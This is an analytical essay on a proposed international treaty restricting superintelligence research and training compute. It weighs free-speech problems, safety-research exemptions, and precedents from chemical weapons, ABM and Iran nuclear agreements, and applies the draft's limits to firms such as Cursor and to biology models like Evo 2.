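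The draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the final say to a larger council. Under Article III, the council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none would have a veto. If members could not agree within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. The quorum is ten, so six governments could decide if only ten attended. This makes deadlock less likely, but other countries could redefine what American or Chinese laboratories may study over their governments' objections.

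Benson-Tilsen worried that the committee would go wrong because there would be so much pressure to relax the rules and it would be easy to pretend that the boundary was good. He asked for examples of bodies that had done well at developing unclear policies under strong pressure.

The veto protects against some of this pressure, since either government could block a change that favoured the other's companies. It is less useful when both governments want to relax the same rule, for instance because companies in both countries would profit from cheaper training. The division could also loosen the rules gradually through individual answers that each seemed too minor to veto. The people best qualified to judge a new training method would often be those AI companies most want to hire.

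As one safeguard, the technical body can test models trained under the agreement. If models trained with the same amount of computation kept getting better, the division would have reason to suspect that its rulings were too lenient, although the cause might also be secret research or better data.

### Free speech and scientific freedom

Restricting research means restricting what scientists may say to each other. The clause against teaching and publishing prohibited research formally binds governments, but Scher and colleagues intend it to make each government stop both activities in its territory. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations.

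That figure comes without evidence. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. The two figures measure different things, but Scher's implies that considerably more research would continue. Even a 90% reduction would slow progress a great deal, so the case for a ban does not depend on stopping everyone.

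In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which a treaty can't override. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if they work privately and have never seen a government document. Officials can then release whatever they consider safe. A 1954 revision let private companies receive some of the information so that they could build a civilian nuclear industry.

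The courts have never settled whether this doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but the order failed to keep the information secret. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

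Secrecy would be harder to justify for AI research than for hydrogen bomb design, because many businesses use published AI training methods while few need to know how to build a bomb. Scher also notes that valuable AI methods are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

Scher and colleagues cite other American precedents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid patent applicants to disclose or even use their inventions, and the government has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Arms export rules also restricted cryptography until 1996. But this history also supports the objection, because in 2000 a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

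Drafters could reduce the legal risk by restricting conduct before they restrict speech. A government can withdraw its research funding fairly easily, and it can regulate experiments on monitored chips. A general ban on publishing would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. If an American court struck it down, the United States would be in breach of the agreement while China continued to enforce the same rule on its researchers.

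Some scientists might accept limits voluntarily. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous recombinant DNA experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. But they gave up only a small set of experiments in a field they could otherwise continue to develop, while an AI researcher might have to give up a whole career.

The book draft also allows monitoring of the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers in restricted and neighbouring fields, while the MIRI draft drops "whereabouts". A footnote in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests that governments might treat deliberately seeking to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher acknowledges that some methods of enforcing research rules could be used for political repression or to suppress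 legitimate research. A broader definition of restricted research would expose more people to that risk.

Others object mainly to how long a ban would last. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and supports creating an AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the American bill as a permanent, unilateral ban on research. According to the summary Sanders and Casar published, the bill would ban developing and deploying superintelligence. The summary does not mention research separately. Marcus's objection applies less directly to the MIRI draft, which is international and meant to end once building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades, so some researchers might never see the restrictions lifted.

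### Research on AI safety

A halt is partly meant to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, but the MIRI draft's article on research has no exemption for safety work. The draft's exemption for large training runs mentions safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, but not research into better ways of controlling it.

Much safety research would be free anyway. Scientists could study how existing models work internally, look for ways to detect deception, or test whether a model follows instructions. They could also train new models within the compute limits. Safety methods that make models more capable are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the better ones, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. A similar discovery could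 fall under the clause on training methods even if the researchers only wanted safer models.

Some people who favour slow, internationally controlled development over a halt see this as a major fault in the draft. They argue that safety researchers learn more from capable models, which can also help with the research, and that a research ban would slow the work needed to end the halt. A defender of the draft replied that researchers could ask the international body for more computing power, and a panel of independent experts could check whether they needed it. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems can be relied on to work out how to control superintelligence, since building more capable systems for this purpose could itself be dangerous.

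The book draft does not exempt safety research either, but it gives the research slightly more support by letting countries contribute to it voluntarily. A clearer agreement would place safety work that changes training methods in the controlled category by default. Researchers could then continue under supervision, and the division could let them publish a method for making models more honest while withholding any part that made training much cheaper.

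## How earlier arms control agreements drew similar lines

Arms control negotiators have faced similar problems. The same chemical can be used to make ink or mustard gas, and a centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Agreements on chemical weapons, missile defence and Iran's nuclear programme each allowed some work on a technology and banned the rest.

### Chemicals and the purpose test

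The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, defines chemical weapons first by purpose. Article II covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

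Intentions are hard to prove, but inspectors can weigh a stockpile and judge whether the amount fits its stated purpose. A laboratory can believably say that it keeps a few grams of nerve agent to test an antidote, but a pesticide company can't believably explain fifty tonnes of an ingredient that none of its products use.

The definition also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the Novichok family was on none of the schedules, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. The rules on declaring these agents applied only after members added them to the schedules the following year.

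According to UK government guidance from 2016, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare.

| Chemicals | Example | Declare a plant above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g a year, for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, most toxic | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
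| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial use. The convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets each country hold up to one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A country must make most of its supply at a single small plant, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres and no production lines set up to run continuously.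 An inspector can see from the equipment that the plant could not quickly produce an arsenal. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters similarly makes prohibited work slow.

The middle group is the closest to commercial AI, because its chemicals have both legitimate customers and military uses. Under the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, an ink factory that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must be declared but gets no routine inspections. If it uses fifteen tonnes, inspectors may come with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. The declaration gives the amounts the factory used last year and expects to use next year, its capacity, and the type of product it makes. If the factory later plans additional work, the government must report it at least five days before it begins. Inspectors compare these figures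 with the factory's records, take samples, and check that nobody has diverted the chemical or made any Schedule 1 chemicals.

Rules for the largest industries are looser. The *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows five days' notice and a one-day visit, with sites chosen at random. The *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* does the same for plants that make unlisted chemicals. These plants are relevant, according to the British guidance, because their equipment is so versatile. A country can receive no more than 20 inspections a year across both groups, and fewer if it has under 340 sites. If a country had 1,000 sites, each would wait at least 50 years on average between visits. Industry can tolerate that burden, but inspections this rare work mainly as a deterrent.

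### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention also lets any member that suspects another of cheating demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in that country's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for missions arranged case by case, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The update explains that the convention's drafters designed the procedure for a different security environment. Governments probably also hesitate because a formal accusation may require them to reveal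 intelligence sources, and will embarrass them if inspectors find nothing.

Practical arrangements have also lapsed or were never made. By May 2025, 51 members had not designated the airports or other points where inspectors could enter, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies the inspectors could use.

Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden AI chips. Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a right to demand inspections may not be enough. A treaty could give each government a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, as some American and Soviet missile treaties did, so that requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

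Syria shows how much the routine system depends on honest declarations. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (AFP, May 2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. By then the government that made the declaration was no longer in power, and its successor was helping with the search. The OPCW had information about one of the locations from the former government's chemical weapons experts (OPCW, 2026).

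### What the purpose test offers an AI treaty

An AI treaty could copy the test by asking whether the type and amount of a company's training fit its declared product. A company that says it makes a tumour detector should be training on scans. If it buys enough computing power to train a large language model and fills its storage with web text, inspectors could identify the mismatch without having to determine what the company intends. A similarly broad prohibition would also cover new training methods, and lists would serve only to guide inspections.

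But the chemical rules also depend on physical properties that software lacks. If a factory buys 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol and its products account for 19, it has to explain the missing tonne. A company can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. Inspectors can instead account for computing time, since a chip that spends an hour on one job can't spend the same hour on another at full speed.

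Laboratories can also tell ink from mustard gas because they are different substances, while a single general model can do both permitted and prohibited work. The purpose test would work well for the imaging company but badly for the startup with a coding assistant, because the startup's declared purpose requires a model with general abilities. For companies like that, the treaty would have to rely mainly on the quantity limit.

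### Missile defence and the start of field testing

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if either built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Each agreed to defend no more than two small areas, later reduced to one.

The treaty also restricted work on future defences. In a letter sending the text to President Nixon, the US Department of State (1972) explained that neither country could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each could still develop fixed land-based systems, but could test them only at agreed ranges and with no more than 15 launchers.

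The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty does not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that year that the ban on development began when a country started field tests of a prototype or a rough working model. Earlier laboratory work was allowed. Smith said that verification was an important reason for putting the boundary there. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and a satellite can photograph a missile test but not a laboratory experiment. Each country relied on its own satellites and other sensors, and both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide anything from them.

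This boundary left much research legal. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* lists research and laboratory testing of any type of missile defence as permitted. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported looser rules, still described the American programme under the strict reading as "vigorous", with design studies and laboratory tests of new technologies.

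The negotiators accepted this partly because laboratory work alone could not give either country a defence, since a government was unlikely to rely for its survival on an interceptor that had never flown. AI research has no equivalent of flight testing, a stage that every developer must go through in the open. Many important methods came from small experiments, so a rule that applied only to large training runs would leave much of that research legal. It would still cover methods whose value appears only at scale, and it would be much easier to enforce than the MIRI draft's restrictions on research.

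The treaty did restrict one kind of information. Each country agreed not to give others blueprints or technical descriptions drawn up specially for building the systems the treaty limited. This restriction was much narrower than a ban on publishing research, because it covered only instructions for making a particular device.

### A radar with a permitted purpose

Large radars posed much the same problem as general AI models. Phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, are useful for air defence and air traffic control, but powerful ones can also track incoming warheads. The two governments multiplied a radar's average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square metres. If the result exceeded three million, they allowed the radar only in certain places or for certain purposes, such as tracking satellites.

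In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. American officials said its location and orientation suited it to early warning of missile attack. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

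The formula worked, in that nobody disputed that the radar was large enough to need an exemption, but the claim about its purpose took six years to resolve. An AI treaty with exemptions for large medical or driving models could face similar claims, without visible evidence like the direction a radar faces to check them against. Requiring approval before an exempt training run starts, as the MIRI draft does, would at least mean that the parties argue about its purpose before the run.

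### The dispute of 1985

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, revealed in a television interview that the administration had reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to Kennedy, a law professor who examined the claim, the new interpretation allowed the United States to develop and test space-based lasers and particle beams without limit, as long as it did not deploy them.

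The dispute was over how the ABM Treaty applied to technology that didn't yet exist. The treaty defined an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and added that such systems "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. A separate agreed statement made limits on future systems "based on other physical principles" subject to discussion. Supporters of the broad reading concluded that the ban on developing space-based systems covered only the three kinds of component that existed in 1972. Opponents replied that a space laser for shooting down missiles was an ABM system because of its function, whatever its components.

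The State Department's 1972 letter supports the opponents because it says the treaty defines these systems by their function. But its passage on future technology discusses only deployment, which gave the other side some basis for its argument.

The Soviet government called the planned programme a violation. Smith complained that the new reading would gut the treaty, and many European allies opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Nitze (1985), who advised Reagan on arms control, recommended assuring Congress and the allies that the programme would stay within its published plan. Before the end of October, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, but maintained that the broad one was justified.

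The legal argument continued for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported that in 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the ratification debate and found "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood the treaty to ban such development. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department lawyer behind the broad reading, replied in a 300-page study that the treaty was ambiguous and that the Senate had been misled about its meaning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. Congress refused to pay for tests that the narrow reading prohibited, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading.

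The ABM Treaty's boundary at field testing mostly held, but Congress and the allies had to defend it because the treaty's wording was incomplete. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by defining restricted research in the text instead of leaving the definition to testimony or commentary. They would also need to state that the rules apply to AI built on new principles. Otherwise, a company that replaced neural networks with something better might argue, as Reagan's lawyers did about the ABM Treaty, that the treaty covered only the technology its authors knew.

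### The speed limits of 1997

The ABM Treaty allowed countries to build theatre defences, which protect troops and cities against shorter-range missiles. But countries could not give these defences the ability to stop long-range nuclear missiles, called strategic missiles, or test them for that purpose. The treaty did not precisely define a strategic missile.

The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that better theatre defences made this gap a problem. In 1972 the two countries counted an old Soviet submarine missile as strategic, though its range was only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. An American defence against that missile might have been illegal under the old standard, even if it were of little use against modern Russian missiles.

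The United States first proposed to count an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had destroyed a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that an interceptor could have untested abilities, and wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor itself to 3 kilometres a second.

After nearly four years of talks, the parties reached a compromise. The *First Agreed Statement* (1997) of the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, covered slower interceptors, and the commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster ones.

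| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Target speed in tests | Up to 5 km/s | Up to 5 km/s |
| Target range in tests | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| Based in space | Always treated as faster | Banned |
| Legal status | Permitted automatically | Each country judged its own systems |

The first column is a legal safe harbour, meaning that a developer who stayed within all three figures did not have to prove that an interceptor was useless against strategic missiles. The other country could check the figures by tracking test flights, and the two countries also agreed to give notice of tests and exchange information. The statements ruled out some obvious evasions, for example by counting a missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target as an interceptor in all its later launches.

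The numerical thresholds did not settle the hardest cases. The US Army's main new system, at about 2.8 kilometres a second, fell just inside the safe harbour. Two options for the Navy, at between 4 and 4.8 kilometres a second, fell outside it, and Russia worried most about interceptors of this kind. Each government would decide for itself whether its own fast interceptors complied. Companies negotiating over an AI compute limit could likewise be expected to push for a figure just above their own next training run, and the hardest cases might end up with no rule.

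The United States also had an older, informal screen called the Foster Box, after the Pentagon official who described it in 1972. A test against a target faster than 2 kilometres a second, or at an altitude above 40 kilometres, needed further review but was not automatically a violation. The MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold works similarly, except that foreign inspectors do the review.

The agreed statements never took effect. President Clinton planned to send them to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved the START II treaty on nuclear weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton never sent the statements. Some members of Congress already thought the ABM Treaty was obsolete, or feared that the United States would limit its own defences to avoid arguments with Russia. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the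 United States left in June 2002, as the nonprofit NTI records. The speed limits are therefore a precedent for writing such a line, but there is no record of how well it would have worked.

The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to construct. A country would then have some time to respond if a rival outside the agreement began to catch up.

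Russia's objection to the American proposal applies even more strongly to AI. Without flight tests, an interceptor's designers can't be confident that it works, so a limit on tests also limits what they can build. A model, however, gains its abilities during training, whether or not anyone tests them afterwards. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to specify the size and content of the training run rather than rely on what the finished model had demonstrated.

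### Iran's list of permitted centrifuges

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, went further than the other two agreements in regulating research. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that power stations and bombs need. Better centrifuges do this faster, which would shorten the time Iran needed to make a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium at its Natanz site with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and restricted research on better models for ten years.

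The first annex of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal listed the centrifuges Iran was permitted to build or test. Iran could test only four advanced types with uranium. It could run one IR-5 and up to ten connected IR-4s. It could test single machines and intermediate groups of the more powerful IR-6 and IR-8 at first, and up to 30 of each only after eight and a half years. It could also spin up to two machines of each of seven named types without uranium to check their mechanics. Iran agreed not to build or test any other gas centrifuge.

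The deal also separated research from production. Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only at a pilot plant at Natanz. When it tested groups of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, it had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together through welded pipes, so that engineers could measure how well the centrifuges worked without keeping the enriched uranium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could verify most of this by counting machines and examining pipes. It also monitored Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, which made it harder to build a secret stock of machines. Borderline cases were still disputed. The published text did not specify how many machines an "intermediate" group could contain. In May 2019 the agency reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s and that technical discussions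 about them were continuing.

The MIRI draft's technique whitelist also permits only what is on a list. But a centrifuge has a known design, so Iran's list could even have a separate entry for a variant called the IR-6s. A programmer can change a training method in an afternoon by editing a few lines of code. The technical body would have to decide how large a change makes a method new, or engineers would need its approval for almost everything they tried.

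### The ban on modelling a bomb

Section T of the same annex banned research that could help Iran design a nuclear weapon. It covered explosively driven neutron sources, systems for setting off explosives at many points at once, and certain high-speed cameras for studying explosions. Some of this equipment has civilian uses, so the commission that oversaw the deal could approve the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear work under monitoring. The section also banned, without exception, designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate a nuclear explosive device.

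Section T of the Iran nuclear deal is the closest of the three precedents to a ban on software research, and it was the hardest to verify. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, told Reuters that the agency's tools for verifying Section T were limited. Other parts of the deal required Iran to submit declarations or give inspectors access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. Russia argued that the agency had no mandate to verify the section, while the United States wanted it to do so.

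The IAEA investigated Iran's work from before the deal and concluded in December 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. So outsiders can find evidence of banned computer work, but in this case the finding came at least six years after the work had ended.

Uranium was easier for inspectors to detect because it leaves traces that they can pick up by wiping surfaces, sometimes years later. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, resolving the dispute could take up to 24 days, which is usually too short to remove every trace of uranium but more than enough to delete a computer program. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have an advantage because experiments on general models usually need specialised chips, which can be counted. For small experiments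 and work on paper, they would be in much the same position as Amano's inspectors.

A narrow ban can be useful even when inspectors can't check it routinely. No exception allowed Iran to simulate a nuclear explosive, so a single authentic document showing that it had done so would have established a violation. An AI company could far more easily explain away evidence that it had worked on "general capabilities", since most of the methods involved also have commercial uses.

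### What remained after the deal collapsed

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and announced in September that it would no longer observe the limits on centrifuge research. In February 2021 it stopped the additional monitoring that the deal required. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, over objections from Russia and China.

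Britain, France and Germany had warned that Iran's research was giving it knowledge that no later agreement could take away. Iran could dismantle its new centrifuges, but its engineers would still know how to build them. Similarly, a country that left an AI treaty for two years and then rejoined would keep what its researchers had learned about training methods. The other members might have to lower the compute limits for everyone to allow for that knowledge.

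## Sorting companies into permitted, supervised and prohibited work

The MIRI draft has separate articles on definitions, training, chips and research, and a company would have to read them together to learn whether its work was legal. It could do so by answering seven questions in order.

| Question | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the work change a model's parameters? | If not, skip to question 6. |
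| 2. Did the model exist before the agreement? | If so, each run has a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. A new model has a ceiling of 10^24 for its first run and 10^23 for later ones. |
| 3. How many FLOP will the run use? | Up to 10^22, it needs no approval. Above the ceiling, it is illegal without an exemption. In between, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it. |
| 4. Are all the methods on the technique whitelist? | If not, no run above 10^22 FLOP may use them. |
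| 5. Is the model application-specific? | If so, the technical body may lift the ceiling or presume approval below it. |
| 6. Does the work improve methods for training general models? | If so, it may be controlled or prohibited research, whatever the size of the run. |
| 7. Do the chips exceed 16 H100-equivalents? | If so, they must be in a declared facility under monitoring. |

A company would have to answer these questions for each activity, because one business can do permitted, supervised and prohibited work at the same time. The company's name for an activity doesn't affect how it is classified. AI companies often call a long run that adds knowledge to a finished model "continued pretraining", but the draft's lower ceiling for post-training still applies if the model is an older one.

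The draft should state whether adding parameters counts as changing them. Many companies fine-tune cheaply by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the original ones. One assessor could call this a training run because it optimises part of the combined system, while another could disagree because the original model is unchanged. Defining a training run as any process that "changes or adds" parameters would make it clear that training an adapter counts.

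Research comes after compute in the table because a run can be small enough to need no approval and still be restricted. Before training its own coding model, Cursor tried part of its method on a smaller model that uses about three billion parameters per token, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Under the draft's compute limits, Cursor could train that smaller model on roughly 500 billion tokens without approval. But the research rules would still apply if Cursor were looking for a much better way to train general models.

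The chip limit affects even a company that trains nothing. A business with two servers of eight H100s each is exactly at the limit and can keep them in its office. A third server in the same building would create a covered chip cluster. Scher and colleagues expect that some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Many startups already rent chips remotely, and their cloud company would handle the declaration.

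### Three illustrative companies

The sums below are illustrations and use the formula of six operations per parameter per training token.

| Work | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An app built on another company's model by prompting | None | Permitted |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens | 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP | Permitted without approval |
| Training an existing open model with 32 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval |
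| Training the same model on one trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The app company has the simplest case. It rents the model over an API, so it has no AI chips to declare either.

The company that fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model would finish its run in under four hours on 16 H100s, and it could use 47 times as much data before it needed approval. With that margin, an inspector could be confident that the company was within the rules without examining its accounts closely.

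The company with the 32-billion-parameter model would need approval to train on about 52 billion tokens or more, and would be prohibited from training on about 520 billion or more. These limits are clear if the company trains on text it already has. They are less clear if it uses reinforcement learning, has the model generate 100 billion tokens of attempts at programming tasks, and trains on the best 20 billion. The training takes 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval, but generating all the attempts takes another 6.4 × 10^21, bringing the total to just over 10^22. Two fair assessors could disagree about whether the company needed approval, because the draft doesn't make clear whether generation counts. Adding one clause would fix this, stating that a run includes the computation used to generate its training data.

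### Large biology models

Some biology models are as large as general models from a few years ago. EvolutionaryScale reported that the largest version of ESM3, its protein design model, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which analyses and generates DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its training.

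Both models already exist, so their owners could keep using them. A new model trained with as much compute as either one would exceed the ceiling and need an exemption. An assessor could establish this in minutes for a successor to Evo 2. A successor to ESM3 would be only 7% over, well within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates, so its developer might reasonably calculate a total just under the ceiling. Requiring the developer's highest credible estimate to be below the ceiling would stop the developer from relying on such a total, although honest companies would lose some of their allowance.

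It is less certain that such a model qualifies for an exemption. The MIRI draft's article on training exempts medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. Evo 2 is a research tool for all of biology, so it is hard to classify as medical technology. The article on research is more helpful because it exempts work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", and a model that processes only DNA easily meets that condition. If both articles used this condition, a biology laboratory could predict whether its model would be exempt.

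"Safe" also needs a definition. DNA models are very unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but one might help somebody design a dangerous virus. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for this reason. One official might refuse an exemption because of that danger, while another might leave it to biosecurity law. Since the treaty is about superintelligence, the exemption should probably depend only on the risk of superintelligence, with a separate biosecurity review.

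Even an exempt laboratory might not be able to use the methods it wanted. Evo 2 runs on StripedHyena 2, a network design built to handle very long sequences more efficiently than a transformer. In 2023, Together AI released a language model based on an earlier version of StripedHyena. Evo 2's purpose is biology research, but its design might also allow developers to train general models with less compute. The copying test, in which inspectors try the new component on language, would be the best way to decide how to classify the work.

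The draft also leaves a gap for laboratories that want to train an existing biology model further. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train Evo 2 on newly sequenced plant genomes. This is three times the post-training ceiling, but the draft describes exemptions only for runs above 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could decide that its power to permit larger runs also covers smaller ones, or that the text gives it no power to permit this run. Drafters could fix this by allowing exemptions from "whichever limit applies".

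### A coding company that retrains an open model

Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 by retraining Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, the same number as in the illustration above. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 gives no total for tokens or FLOP.

Two public statements allow a rough estimate of Cursor's share of the compute behind its models. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share at 85% for Composer 2.5.

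We also need the compute used to train Kimi. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) reports that Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The website Build Fast with AI interprets one of Cursor's charts as showing equal shares of the compute for K2 and K2.5. If that means Moonshot used another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to produce K2.5, the base model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

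| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of the compute | About 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's training, if the base took 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's training, if the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Multiple of the post-training limit | 90 to 180 | 170 to 340 |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because the sources for Kimi are weak and Cursor hasn't explained how it measures compute. But even the lowest is 90 times the limit. Cursor's report names four phases of training, and if each counted as a separate run, the average would still be more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty didn't count the compute used to generate attempts, the rest would still exceed the limit unless generating attempts took about 99% of Cursor's total.

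If a treaty were signed today, the test would allow Cursor to keep selling Composer 2.5 but not to do another round of training on that scale. With a base model like Kimi K2.5, it could train on about 520 billion tokens, using roughly 1% of the compute that went into Composer 2. The product might keep more than 1% of the benefit, because Cursor found that the model's error on its own code fell in proportion to the logarithm of training, so early training helped far more per token than later training. Cursor's report does not contain the figures needed to work out how good a Composer trained with 1% of the compute would be.

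Cursor could ask for an exemption on the grounds that Composer is application-specific, and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it is. Cursor calls Composer 2 "a specialized model", and the largest gain was on Cursor's own programming benchmark, where Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. But in Cursor's tests, the score on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, also rose from 47.3 to 61.7. Cursor complains that many Terminal-Bench tasks, such as computing chess moves, are abstract puzzles instead of normal software engineering, which makes the gain look more like general ability. The treaty could settle this by naming software engineering as a general capability. That would burden coding companies, but AI research is largely programming, and exempting the best programming models would defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

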